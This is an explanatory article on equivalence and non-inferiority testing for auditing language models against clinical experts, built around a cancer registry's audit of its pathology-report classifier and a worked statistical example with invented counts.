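# Equivalence and non-inferiority tests for auditing language models against clinical experts

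## Why "no significant difference" is not enough, and how one cancer registry audited its model

Equivalence and non-inferiority tests, which come from drug research, are statistical methods for showing that one thing is close enough to another, or at least not much worse. An ordinary statistical test looks for a difference between two treatments. In these tests, researchers first choose the smallest difference that would be unacceptable, called the margin (δ), and then check whether the data rule out a difference that large. Equivalence means that the true difference lies within the margin in both directions. Non-inferiority is the one-sided claim that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, though it may be better.

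Health organisations now face the same kind of question about language models, the AI systems that process text. When a model takes over work from clinical experts, such as sorting laboratory reports, the organisation needs to know that the model is not worse than the experts by more than an acceptable amount. The model does not have to be better. Published comparisons of models with clinicians often report "no significant difference", which is a much weaker finding than it sounds.

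### What a non-significant result leaves open

*Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026) tested two AI systems and nine physicians in Turkey on 25 multiple-choice questions about aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. One system took the majority vote of three models (GPT-4V, Med-PaLM 2 and BioGPT), and the other was ChatGPT-5.2. The physicians were three radiologists, three emergency specialists and three cardiovascular surgeons. The three-model system answered 23 of the 25 questions correctly (92%), and ChatGPT-5.2 answered 24 (96%). The surgeons as a group got 72 of 75 answers right (96%), the radiologists 92% and the emergency specialists 89.3%. No overall difference between an AI system and a group of physicians was statistically significant.

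The combined system scored 92% and the surgeons 96%. The 25 questions are a sample of all possible questions about aortic dissection, and a hospital cares about true accuracy, the share each side would get right over all of them. The null hypothesis is the starting assumption that a test may reject. In an ordinary comparison, it is that the two true accuracies are equal. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. For this pair, Ekingen and Ucdal report p = 0.482, well above that threshold.

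A test can make two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means announcing a difference that does not exist. The 0.05 threshold limits the rate of these errors to 5%, but it does not limit type II errors, which are failures to reject a false null hypothesis, here missing a difference that does exist. The type II error rate depends mostly on the size of the study. Researchers describe this risk using power, the probability that a study reaches the hoped-for conclusion when the true difference has a stated value. For an ordinary test the hoped-for conclusion is "there is a difference", so power is one minus the type II error rate.

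Ekingen and Ucdal calculate that their study, with 25 questions, had roughly 15–25% power to detect a gap of 10 percentage points. If an AI system really were 10 points worse than the physicians, about 75 to 85 out of a hundred such studies would still report no significant difference.

The confidence interval also shows this weakness. It is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For 23 correct answers out of 25, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 99%. The result is compatible with a system that gets one question in four wrong and with one that gets one in a hundred wrong, and few hospitals would treat those two systems alike.

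The combined system could have scored 84% against the surgeons' 96% and still come out as "not significantly different". Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions in small samples, gives p = 0.063 for 21 of 25 against 72 of 75, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. This treats every answer as independent, a simplification, since each surgeon answered all 25 questions. Ekingen and Ucdal also lowered the threshold to 0.008 to allow for the number of comparisons they were making, and at that threshold even 20 of 25, a 16-point gap, would not have been significant. Perversely, a smaller study makes a significant difference harder to find, so anyone who wants to report "no significant difference" can do so by asking very few questions.

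Ekingen and Ucdal write that readers should treat their non-significant results as inconclusive, and they call for future studies with at least 100 to 200 questions. But in the same paper they describe the AI systems as "statistically equivalent" to the physicians because the pooled scores, 94.0% and 92.4%, did not differ significantly.

They also ran an equivalence test, with a margin of 10 points in either direction. They used the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which declares equivalence only if one test rules out a difference below the lower limit and another rules out a difference above the upper limit. Three of their five comparisons passed: all AI answers against all physicians, ChatGPT-5.2 against the surgeons, and the combined system against the radiologists. The combined system against the surgeons did not pass, because the interval for that difference runs from 12.1 points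 worse to 4.1 points better, which extends beyond the 10-point limit. The ordinary test, on the same 25 questions, had found no significant difference for this pair. The two results are compatible because the study was too small to show either a difference or equivalence.

The three passes also deserve caution. For the combined system against the radiologists, the paper gives an interval of plus or minus 8.4 points. A textbook calculation that treats the answers as independent gives about 10.3, which would fail. Everyone answered the same questions, so matching the answers question by question might have produced a narrower interval, but the paper describes no such analysis. The paper also has smaller oddities. Its question-by-question table lists 70 correct answers for the radiologists and 66 for the emergency specialists, but the text gives 69 and 67. It dates the study to November 2025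 but the queries to the models to January 2025.

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the same point in the wider field of language model evaluation. It states that "we observed no effect" is not a valid way to claim that two conditions agree, and recommends TOST with a margin fixed in advance. The paper compared three pairs of measurement conditions on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with a tight margin of 0.015 on the Brier score, which measures the error in stated probabilities. It reported all three comparisons as inconclusive, so even 198 questions, eight times as many as in the aortic dissection study, can be too few when the margin is narrow.

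### From generic drugs to deployed models

Drug regulators faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. The maker of a generic drug wants to show that the body absorbs its copy to nearly the same extent and at nearly the same speed as the original, not that the copy works better. If failing to find a difference were enough, the maker's best strategy would be to run a small, noisy study. Regulators came to require instead that the data rule out any difference beyond fixed limits.

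A similar question arose in trials that compare a new drug with an established one. Researchers run these trials because giving patients a placebo can be unethical once an effective treatment exists. If the new drug is cheaper or easier to take, it is enough to show that it does not work much worse. A trial designed to show this is called a non-inferiority trial.

Both kinds of trial reverse the usual null hypothesis, so the starting assumption is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to overturn it. A type I error now means declaring two treatments equivalent when they differ by an unacceptable amount, and the 5% ceiling applies to that error. Power now means the chance of establishing equivalence when the treatments are alike or differ only by some stated small amount. A small, noisy study no longer helps its sponsor, because its wide confidence interval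 will extend past the margin.

Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, applied this reasoning to auditing a model in daily use. In their audit, a random sample is drawn from the documents that the model processes in its actual work, experts judge the same documents, and the auditors compare the results. This is a narrower sense of "audit" than the one in AI policy, where the word covers almost any procedure for managing the risks of a deployed model, including checks for bias and legal compliance. Before release, developers usually test a model on documents from the same collection as the training data. If that collection is unlike the real stream of documents, the test result will be misleading, as happened to Gondara and colleagues.

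### The British Columbia Cancer Registry's audit

The British Columbia Cancer Registry records every new case of reportable cancer among residents of the Canadian province. It gets most of its information from pathology reports, in which laboratory doctors describe the tissue they have examined. Only some tumours are reportable. The registry's staff give the example of a high-grade carcinoma in the pelvis, which is reportable, and a basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) on the eyebrow, which is not.

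According to *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2024), the registry receives about 855,000 reports a year. It discards some 285,000 of them, such as those of people who live outside the province, and runs the rest through eMaRC Plus, a program from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that searches for listed terms. The program misses very few reportable tumours, but of the roughly 127,000 reports it flags each year, some 38,000 turn out not to be reportable. Tumour registrars, the trained specialists who are the experts in this case, used to read all 127,000. BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research* describes a two-year backlog and mentions a minute per report as a fast reader's pace. At that pace, reading the flagged reports would take more than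 2,100 hours a year.

The registry wanted a language model to take over this second sorting. It used models from the BERT family, which are small language models dating from 2018 that put texts into categories and do not hold conversations. They are old technology by the standards of late 2026, and the case is best read as history, though Gondara and colleagues point out that their audit procedure would work the same way for any model.

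The first model had several stages. The software extracted the relevant parts of a report, and a BERT-based model then checked which of a set of statements the text supported, for example that it named a reportable type of tumour or a non-reportable site. A random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, used those findings to classify the report. BC Cancer describes a similar question-and-answer system, probably the same one, designed in early 2021 and piloted from September to November 2022.

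To develop the model, the team used 40,000 reports from 2021 that eMaRC had flagged and people had since checked by hand, setting aside 20% as a test set. On the test set, the model correctly labelled 98% of the reportable reports and 90% of the non-reportable ones. The first figure matters more because a missed tumour drops out of the province's cancer statistics, while a false alarm takes up only a minute of somebody's time. The model met the registry's 98% target, which was based on the accuracy of its own registrars, so it appeared ready for use.

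The audit was meant to test whether this held up in production. Gondara, Simkin and Devji modeled it on a single-blind equivalence trial, with the language model as one treatment and the registrars as the other. They took a random sample of the reports that eMaRC had flagged and gave each report to both the model and the registrars. Statisticians call this a paired design, since the two sides judge the same documents. In a drug trial, pairing can cause trouble because the first treatment may still be affecting the patient when the second one starts. Pathology reports avoid this problem because reading a report doesn't change it. Pairing also means that both sides face the same long or confusing reports.

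The registrars were blinded. Their simple on-screen interface hid whether eMaRC or a model had already classified a report, so that an earlier classification could not sway them. They followed the usual national and international rules on which tumours to record, and they had one minute per report. The registrars were both the comparator and the source of the correct answers.

Gondara and colleagues give several reasons for choosing an equivalence trial. They had no interest in showing that the model was better than the registrars, only that it performed on a par with them and could cope with the volume. They also worried about the opposite fault to the one in the aortic dissection study: with enough reports, a difference of half a percentage point can be statistically significant and still make no practical difference. And they expected an equivalence trial to need fewer reports than a trial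 designed to show superiority, which mattered because registrars' time was scarce. (Statisticians usually expect the reverse.)

The registry set the margin at 2 percentage points, meaning it would accept the model if the model and the registrars differed by less than that. It assumed the registrars were 98% accurate, based on earlier estimates. It allowed a type I error rate of 5% and required 97.5% power, which is higher than the 80% or 90% common in drug trials. It then used a standard formula for drug trials with two separate groups of patients to calculate a sample size of 1,506 reports. Reading each report once, at a minute per report, would take about 25 hours.

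Even 25 hours was hard to schedule all at once, so the team later split the sample into twelve equal parts. The registrars could then review about 126 reports a month and complete the sample by the end of the year.

In the first audit, the production model correctly labelled 85% of the reportable reports, not 98%, and 70% of the non-reportable ones, not 90%. Gondara and colleagues do not give the confidence interval for the difference between the model and the registrars, but they report that it fell outside the 2-point margin and conclude that the model performed worse than the experts. Of the 127,000 reports that eMaRC flags in a year, roughly 89,000 are reportable. A model that catches 85% of them misses more than 13,000, compared with about 1,800 for a model that catches 98%.

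The team traced the failure to two causes. The first was the training data. The team had deliberately included every kind of non-reportable tumour in the 40,000 reports, so rare kinds made up a much larger share of the collection than of the registry's real intake. The test set came from the same reports, so it had the same distortion and could not reveal the problem.

The second cause was the design of the model. The random forest classified a report as reportable when its score passed a fixed threshold. The team had tuned that threshold on held-out reports from the same collection to reach the accuracy they wanted, but it was no longer right for real reports. The model also had so many stages that it was hard to see where an error came from.

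For the second attempt they drew 40,000 reports from 2021 at random, of which 65% were reportable, as in the registry's real intake. They replaced the chain of stages with two BERT-type models, GatorTron and BlueBERT, which other groups had already trained on medical text. Each model received a somewhat different portion of the report, and the system classified a report as reportable if either model did. This rule catches more tumours but also raises more false alarms. In 2022, one model alone caught 95% of the reportable reports, the other caught 97%, and the two together caught 98%, while accuracy on the non-reportable ones fell to 89%. All the training ran on a desktop computer with a single graphics card.

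This time the team tested the new system on 30,400 reports from three different years, though only 400 were from 2023. It averaged 98% on reportable reports and 92% on non-reportable ones. The team then repeated the audit and reported that the models passed, performing in production as they had on the test sets, with the confidence interval for the difference from the registrars within the 2-point margin. The December 2024 preprint doesn't give the accuracies for this second audit or the limits of the interval, so a reader cannot tell by how much the models passed.

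| Stage | Reportable reports labelled correctly | Non-reportable reports labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| First model, test set | 98% | 90% |
| First model, audit | 85% | 70% |
| Retrained models, test sets | 98% | 92% |
| Retrained models, audit | no figure in the preprint | no figure in the preprint |

The retrained models have been in use since January 2024. The registry credits them with saving 900 hours of manual work, which its staff now spend on harder cases. *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* published a journal version of the audit paper in 2025.

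The team later described what it had learned in *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (Gondara, Arbour and colleagues, 2025), where they call test set performance "merely a proxy for production performance". They recommend a small audit with experts before a model goes live, then regular audits, for example every six months. They suggest using the trial-style design to decide how many documents an audit needs.

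In *Adapting Natural Language Processing Models Across Jurisdictions*, Simkin, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) extended the British Columbia registry's work to another province. They took GatorTron and BCCRTron, a version of GatorTron that the British Columbia registry had trained further on about 1.1 million of its own reports, and retrained both on reports from the Newfoundland and Labrador cancer registry. On a test set of 20,777 reports, the two models missed 48 and 54 cancers separately, and 24 when combined. These counts were based on labels that the Newfoundland registry's staff had assigned in their ordinary work. The study did not include a blinded audit against the registrars.

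## The two one-sided tests, step by step

The British Columbia registry accepted its retrained models because the whole confidence interval for the difference between the models and the registrars lay within 2 percentage points of zero. This check gives the same result as the two significance tests that make up TOST, but only for certain kinds of interval, so anyone who plans or judges an audit should know the tests too.

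Regulators first used these tests for generic drugs. In a typical study, a small group of volunteers take the generic and the original on separate occasions, and a laboratory measures how much of each drug reaches their blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the two products as bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 80% and 125%. These averages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high readings than ordinary means are. The limits are symmetric as ratios because if a generic delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the generic.

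The statistical argument comes from Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. The "power approach" was the usual method at the time. A company declared two products equivalent if an ordinary test found no significant difference and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect an unacceptable one. This is better than relying on a non-significant result alone, but it can reject equivalence because a study is more precise. In Schuirmann's example, the limits are 20 units either way and the products differ by 10 units in the study. The products pass if the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimated difference) is 6. They fail if it is 2, because the 10-unit difference is then statistically significant, even though it is within the limits.

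### Two null hypotheses

Let d be the true difference: the model's accuracy minus the experts' accuracy, over all the documents the model will handle. A negative d means that the model is worse. With the registry's margin of 2 points, TOST starts from two null hypotheses:

- The lower null hypothesis is that d is −2 points or less, so the model is worse by at least the margin.
- The upper null hypothesis is that d is +2 points or more, so the model is better by at least the margin.

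If both null hypotheses are false, d lies between −2 and +2, which is what equivalence means. Auditors declare equivalence only if they reject both. If they cannot, they have failed to show equivalence, but they have not shown that the model and the experts differ. Schuirmann points out that a further study might still show equivalence.

In the registry's paper, Gondara and colleagues word the hypotheses differently, and incorrectly. Their null hypothesis is that the model and the experts have "statistically significantly different performance", with a difference of at least δ. Their alternative is that there is no "statistically detectable difference" of at least δ. But significance and detectability are properties of a study's result, and a hypothesis has to be about the true accuracies. Read literally, their alternative would hold for any study too small to detect a gap, which is the mistake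 equivalence testing is meant to prevent. The corrected null hypothesis is that the true accuracies differ by 2 points or more in either direction, and the corrected alternative is that they differ by less than 2 points.

### A worked audit

Suppose that in an audit the model and an expert each judge the same 1,506 reports, the registry's sample size. Reviewers who took no part in the comparison then decide the correct answers, a step called adjudication. The counts below are invented.

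| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 1,456 | 15 | 1,471 |
| Model wrong | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 1,476 | 30 | 1,506 |

The model was right on 97.7% of the reports and the expert on 98.0%. The observed difference is −5/1,506, or −0.33 percentage points. The 1,456 reports that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong cancel out, so the difference comes only from the 35 discordant reports, where exactly one of the two was right.

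The standard error also depends mainly on the discordant documents. Let b be the number that only the model got right (15), c the number that only the expert got right (20), and n the number of reports. Then:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Each discordant document moves the difference up or down by one document, so 35 of them produce a chance variation of about √35, or 5.9 documents. Dividing by 1,506 gives 0.39 percentage points. A formula for two separate groups of documents would ignore the pairing and give 0.53 points, making the interval about a third wider.

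Each test measures how far the observed difference is from one of the limits, in standard errors:

lower test: (observed difference + δ) / standard error = (−0.33 + 2) / 0.39, about 4.2

upper test: (δ − observed difference) / standard error = (2 + 0.33) / 0.39, about 5.9

At a type I error rate of 2.5% per test, each result must exceed 1.96. Both do, so the auditors reject both null hypotheses and declare equivalence. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values, here about 0.00001, from the lower test. In drug studies with a dozen volunteers, the threshold comes from Student's t distribution and is somewhat higher.

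### Why two tests need no correction

Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, as in the aortic dissection study, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. In TOST, however, two tests at 2.5% each do not carry a combined risk of 5%.

Suppose the model is truly 2 points worse than the experts. The lower null hypothesis is then true, and the lower test will wrongly reject it in at most 2.5% of audits. A false declaration of equivalence requires both tests to reject, so it also happens in at most 2.5% of audits. The same argument applies to the upper test if the model is truly 2 points better. The model cannot be both worse and better, so the two risks do not add up to 5%.

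Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union because it holds if either part holds, and rejecting it takes an intersection because both tests must reject. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, used this idea as a common basis for all bioequivalence testing. In the union-intersection method, by contrast, one rejection among several tests is enough. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrects readers who had confused the two methods. Only the union-intersection method requires a stricter significance level for each test. With two independent tests at 2.5%, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 4.9%.

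The same reasoning applies to audits with more than one measure. A registry may want separate results for reportable and non-reportable reports, for example. If the model must pass on both, each comparison can use the full 2.5% without correction, though requiring both lowers even a good model's chance of passing. The registry does need a correction if it would accept a model that passes on either one.

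Hauck and Anderson proposed a test that can find equivalence without rejecting both one-sided hypotheses. Its p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values instead of the larger of them. Schuirmann gives the example of a study with one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40. Neither is close to ruling out an unacceptable difference, but Hauck and Anderson's test gives p = 0.04, which counts as equivalence. Schuirmann writes that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that such a study should have no chance of success.

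### From two tests to one interval

The lower test succeeds when the observed difference plus 2 points is at least 1.96 standard errors. This is the same as requiring the observed difference minus 1.96 standard errors, which is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, to be at least −2. By the same rearrangement, the upper test succeeds when the upper end of the interval is at most +2. Both tests therefore succeed exactly when the whole interval lies within the ±2-point margin. In the worked audit, the interval runs from −1.10 to +0.44, so both tests succeed.

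An ordinary confidence interval splits its error equally between its two ends, so two one-sided tests at 2.5% each match a 95% interval, and two at 5% each match a 90% interval. The 90% interval used in the bioequivalence rule therefore limits false declarations of equivalence to 5%.

This match depends on how researchers build the interval. Berger and Hsu call it a misconception that a 5% equivalence test generally corresponds to a 90% confidence set, and warn that the belief leads to incorrect practice. For example, a 90% interval could leave 1% of the error at the lower end and 9% at the upper end. Its upper end would then be too low, and the upper test would have an error rate of 9%. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft that was open for comment until May 2026, avoids this by calling for symmetric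 intervals, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Most standard methods meet this condition.

Regulators have settled on different levels for different purposes:

| Setting | Level per test | Matching interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bioequivalence of generic drugs | 5% | 90% |
| Non-inferiority trials, FDA guidance of 2016 | 2.5% | 95% |
| Non-inferiority and equivalence trials, European draft of 2025 | 2.5% | 95% |

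The European draft does not cover bioequivalence, so the two conventions coexist. Flight and Julious (2016), in *Practical guide to sample size calculations*, explain where the 2.5% comes from. An ordinary superiority trial uses a two-sided 5% test, but its sponsor gains only if the new treatment turns out better, and the risk of a false positive in that direction is 2.5%. Testing non-inferiority at 2.5% holds the new treatment to the same standard.

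For an audit of a model that takes over clinical work, 2.5% seems the better default, since the audit is more like a clinical comparison than a measurement of blood levels. Whichever level the auditors choose, they should report it as the level of each one-sided test. The registry's paper reports a type I error rate of 5% but not whether the interval used was 90% or 95%.

### "No worse" needs only the lower test

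A claim of non-inferiority requires only the lower test, so the lower end of the 95% interval must be above −2, but the upper end can have any value.

Flight and Julious illustrate the difference with nurse practitioners who take over work from doctors, a situation close to that of a language model. An equivalence study would have to show both that the nurses are as good as the doctors and that the doctors are as good as the nurses. A non-inferiority study needs to show only the first. If the nurses turn out to be better, the non-inferiority study still succeeds, but the equivalence study may fail.

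Sources differ in the order of subtraction. The European draft subtracts the old treatment from the new one, so the lower end of the confidence interval is compared with the margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) subtracts the new drug from the old one, so the upper end is used instead. Some authors also use "equivalence" for the one-sided claim, so readers have to check the hypotheses, not just the label.

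The registry ran an equivalence audit, but its stated aims call for a non-inferiority test. Gondara and colleagues say they chose their design partly to show whether the model was "not significantly worse" than the experts. The upper test was also almost unnecessary, because if the registrars are right 98% of the time, even a perfect model is only 2 points better.

A two-sided claim makes sense when a difference in either direction would do harm. Generic drugs are the standard case, because too little of a drug may not work and too much may be toxic. Similarly, if a new model labels more reports as reportable than a cancer registry's registrars did, the recorded number of cancers will rise in the model's first year, even if the disease is no more common. The audit should then test the share of reports labelled reportable, because equal accuracy does not guarantee equal counts. In the worked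 audit, suppose that half of the expert's 30 errors were missed tumours and half were false alarms, while all 35 of the model's errors were missed tumours. The accuracies would still differ by only 0.33 points, but the model would label a share of reports as reportable that was 2.3 points lower than the expert's.

If an audit uses the experts' own answers as the truth, we cannot use it to distinguish a model that is better than the experts from one that is merely different, so a two-sided test does not solve this problem.

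### Reading the possible results

The interval has to be compared with −2 (the lower limit), zero and +2 (the upper limit). An interval that excludes zero shows a statistically significant difference. The first row of the table below is the worked audit, and all the counts are invented. Every row has 1,506 reports except the last, which has about 151. That row is a tenth of the original sample in the same proportions, so one of its counts is a fraction.

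| Only expert right | Only model right | Difference | 95% interval | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? | Different from the experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | −0.33 | −1.10 to +0.44 | yes | yes | not shown |
| 26 | 10 | −1.06 | −1.84 to −0.28 | yes | yes | yes, worse |
| 14 | 40 | +1.73 | +0.77 to +2.68 | yes | not shown | yes, better |
| 45 | 15 | −1.99 | −3.00 to −0.99 | not shown | not shown | yes, worse |
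| 90 | 20 | −4.65 | −5.99 to −3.30 | no | no | yes, worse |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.33 | −2.8 to +2.1 | not shown | not shown | not shown |

The model with 26 and 10 discordant documents is both non-inferior to the expert and worse than the expert, because the whole interval lies between −2 points and zero. The FDA guidance lists this case as scenario 6 of the possible trial results, in which the new drug meets the non-inferiority standard although the trial shows that it is inferior to the old one. Large samples make this more likely because they can detect small deficits. An honest report gives both findings, so that managers can decide whether the deficit is acceptable. At the registry's volume of 127,000 flagged reports a year, a deficit of 1.06 points means about 1,350 extra misread reports. Managers might reasonably accept that in exchange for the registrars' time, or refuse it. The European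 Medicines Agency likewise says that passing the test does not automatically settle whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

With 14 and 40, the model outperforms the expert but fails the equivalence test because it may be more than 2 points better. An organisation that only wanted to show the model was no worse than the expert, but chose an equivalence test, would have to report this good result as a failure.

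The auditors may also want to report that that model is superior in the ordinary sense. Flight and Julious describe a two-stage procedure in which researchers test non-inferiority first and superiority only if the first test succeeds. Both tests use the same 95% interval, and the fixed order keeps the overall error rate at its stated level. The European draft allows this if the researchers plan it in advance. It is much more restrictive about turning a failed superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial, because researchers who have seen the data can pick a margin that suits them. The draft also warns against tightening the margin afterwards to match the result. In the worked audit, the auditors should report the planned claim of 2 points together with the interval, rather than announce non-inferiority "within 1.2 points" because the interval's lower end is −1.10.

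The rows with 45 and 90 documents that only the expert got right both fail. With 45, the model is worse by anywhere from 1 to 3 points. With 90, the whole interval is below −2, so the audit has shown a deficit larger than the margin. A failed equivalence test does not by itself show such a deficit. Gondara and colleagues do not make this distinction clear in their account of the first audit. They write that they failed to reject the null hypothesis and so concluded that the model's performance was significantly different. They also write that the interval was "outside" the margin, which could mean entirely outside or just not entirely inside. Their conclusion was still almost certainly right. The model caught 85% of the reportable reports, and if about a thousand of the 1,506 were reportable, chance error would account for roughly 2 points either way, far too little to bring the model within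 2 points of 98%.

The audit of 151 reports is inconclusive. Its observed difference is the same −0.33 points, but the interval is too wide to rule out either equal accuracy or an unacceptable loss. An ordinary test for a difference gives p = 0.79. With that rate of discordant documents, the 95% interval extends 2.4 points on each side of the observed difference, so the audit could not have shown equivalence within ±2 points even if the model and the expert had scored the same.

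The significance level also affects the result of the upper test in this small audit. The test's p-value is 0.03, so at the 5% level, but not at 2.5%, the auditors could rule out that the model is 2 or more points better. The lower test has a p-value of 0.09, so it fails at both levels.

### When almost every answer is right

The simple interval used so far can be unreliable when accuracy is near 100%, because it estimates the standard error from the discordant documents, and there may be very few of them. The audit of 151 reports had only three or four.

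In the extreme case, the model and the expert are right and wrong on exactly the same reports in an audit of 150. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0. Taken at face value, 150 reports would establish equivalence for any margin, even a thousandth of a point. The interval is also too narrow, though less severely, whenever chance produces fewer discordant documents than usual.

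Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, solves this with a score method, which computes the standard error on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true. If the model really were 2 points worse, then on at least 2% of all documents the expert would be right and the model wrong. Some discordant documents would have to exist in the long run, whatever the sample happened to contain, so the standard error cannot be zero. The lower test becomes:

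Z = (b − c + nδ) / √(n(2q − δ(1 + δ)))

Here δ is a proportion (0.02), and q is the best estimate of the share of documents that only the expert gets right, given a model that is exactly δ worse. It is the larger solution of a quadratic equation:

2nq² − (b + c + (2n − b + c)δ)q + cδ(1 + δ) = 0

For the worked audit, q is 2.66%, twice the observed share of 20 in 1,506. The standard error rises from 0.39 to 0.47 points, and the test statistic falls from 4.2 to 3.6, still far above 1.96. To get a confidence interval, a computer repeats the calculation for different values of the difference and keeps the values that the test does not reject.

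| Audit | Simple 95% interval | Tango's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,506 reports, 35 discordant | −1.10 to +0.44 | −1.16 to +0.46 |
| About 151 reports, same proportions | −2.8 to +2.1 | −3.8 to +3.0 |
| 150 reports, none discordant | 0 to 0 | −2.5 to +2.5 |

The choice of method hardly matters in the large audit, but in the small one the simple interval is too narrow by about a percentage point at each end. Tango gives a short formula for the smallest sample that can pass when no documents are discordant. With a 2-point margin at the 2.5% level, that minimum is 189 reports.

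Tango also checked the error rates by simulation, with samples of 30, 50 and 80 pairs, a margin of 10 points and a nominal error rate of 5%. He defines equivalence as "not more than" the margin worse, so these were non-inferiority tests as the term is used here. The two older tests, one of which uses the same standard error as the simple interval, had the highest error rates when the new treatment never succeeded where the standard one failed. In that case, they falsely declared non-inferiority in up to 18.7% of simulated studies with 30 pairs, and still in 8.7% with 80 pairs. The score test's error rate stayed between 3.6% and 5.3% in all the simulations.

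Other methods also avoid the collapse to zero. The software guide *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS* describes one that computes a separate interval for each accuracy, then combines the intervals, adjusting for the correlation between the two accuracies. Different methods can give different results on the same data. With 150 reports and no discordant ones, the model passes with the simple interval and fails with Tango's. Auditors should therefore name their method in the protocol, as the European draft requires of drug trials.

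## What counts as a correct answer when experts are the comparator

In the worked audit, adjudicators decided which answers were right. The British Columbia registry had no adjudicators and used its registrars' readings as the reference standard, the answers counted as correct when scoring both sides. The registrars were also the comparator. Gondara and colleagues call the registrars' expert knowledge the "gold-standard".

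Drug trials judge both treatments by an outcome independent of them, such as five-year survival, so the established drug can do badly. But if registrars supply the answer key for a model audit, they score 100% by definition, and every disagreement counts as an error by the model.

### Why a good model fails

If a model agrees with the registrars on 98% of reports, the measured difference is −2 points, exactly on the registry's margin. A model at the margin passes a test at the 2.5% level in about one audit in forty. A larger sample does not raise that chance, because it only estimates the same −2 point difference more precisely.

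In the notation used earlier, b (the number of documents that only the model got right) is always zero, because the expert is never wrong. Tango's lower test then shrinks to a test of whether the disagreement rate is below the margin:

Z = (nδ − c) / √(nδ(1 − δ))

With 1,506 reports and a 2-point margin, the model passes if c, the number of reports on which it disagrees with the registrars, is 19 or fewer (1.3%). It would need a true agreement rate of about 99% to have a 90% chance of passing.

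Another registrar would probably not reach that. If two registrars are each right 98% of the time and make their errors independently, they agree on 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 96.1% of reports. (The second term is there because with only two possible labels, two wrong answers match.) The same sum for other readers gives:

| Reader compared with the registrar | True accuracy | True difference | Agreement with the registrar | Difference on the registrar's key |
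|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | +2.0 | 98.0% | −2.0 |
| Slightly better model | 99% | +1.0 | 97.0% | −3.0 |
| A second registrar | 98% | 0 | 96.1% | −3.9 |
| Model exactly at the margin | 96% | −2.0 | 94.2% | −5.8 |

Every difference comes out about 4 points too low, and even a perfect model almost always fails. Actual agreement may be higher because errors are not fully independent, since a confusing report can mislead everyone. But a model can score well only by sharing the registrar's errors. If it agrees with a 98%-accurate registrar on 99% of reports, it must repeat at least half of the registrar's mistakes.

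This makes the registry's second audit hard to interpret. Gondara and colleagues report that the retrained models matched their test set results of 98% on reportable reports and 92% on the others, or about 96% overall at the registry's mix of reports. If the registrars scored 100%, the models were 4 points behind them overall and 2 points behind on reportable reports, and neither result should have passed.

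The pass would make sense if the team compared the models' 98% on reportable reports with the 98% it had assumed for the registrars. With about 1,000 reportable reports, the 95% interval would be roughly ±0.9 points. But the audit would then be assuming the registrars' accuracy rather than measuring it. Gondara and colleagues say only that the registrars' figure came from "earlier estimates". They don't say how many registrars or reports those estimates covered, or who decided when a registrar was wrong, and they mention no second reading of the audited reports.

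### Models that are better than the experts

The perfect model in the table is hypothetical, but real models do outperform clinicians on some tasks. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared a language model with physicians on a series of diagnostic and management cases. The comparison covered hundreds of physicians at different levels of training, according to EMJ's *Advanced AI Language Model Outperforms Physicians in Reasoning Tasks*. A preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, appeared in December 2024, and the best models are much stronger now.

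In one part of the study, physician reviewers rated diagnoses for 76 emergency department cases without knowing whether a doctor or the model had made them. The medical reference service epocrates reports that at triage, when the least is known about the patient, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians. EMJ reports that the model's rate had risen to as much as 81.6% by hospital admission.

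At triage, the model was right in 51 of the 76 cases and the higher-scoring physician in 42, so the model was right in at least nine cases where the physician was wrong. If the study had used that physician's diagnoses as the answer key, those correct answers would have counted as errors. The physician would have scored 100% and the model at most 88%, reversing the result.

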